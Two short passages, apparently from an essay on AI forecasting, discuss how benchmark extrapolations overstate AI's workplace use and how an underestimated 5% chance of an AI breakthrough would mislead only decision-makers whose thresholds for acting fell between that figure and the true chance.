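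Progress on tests may also overstate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a popular extrapolation of the time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated tasks were 33 and 41 times as long as those AI completed inside the two companies. So a forecaster could predict the next benchmark score correctly and still badly mislead a firm deciding how many people to hire. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well, often by extending straight lines on graphs, did worse at predicting its political and cultural effects, which now matter more to how AI turns out.

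The 5% forecast was good enough for some decisions. If preparing for an AI breakthrough would have cost a mathematics institute less than a twentieth of the loss it would otherwise suffer, it should have prepared even at 5%. The underestimate would have misled only those whose threshold for acting lay between 5% and the true chance. If that chance was 30%, a funder with a threshold of 10% would have done nothing when it should have prepared.
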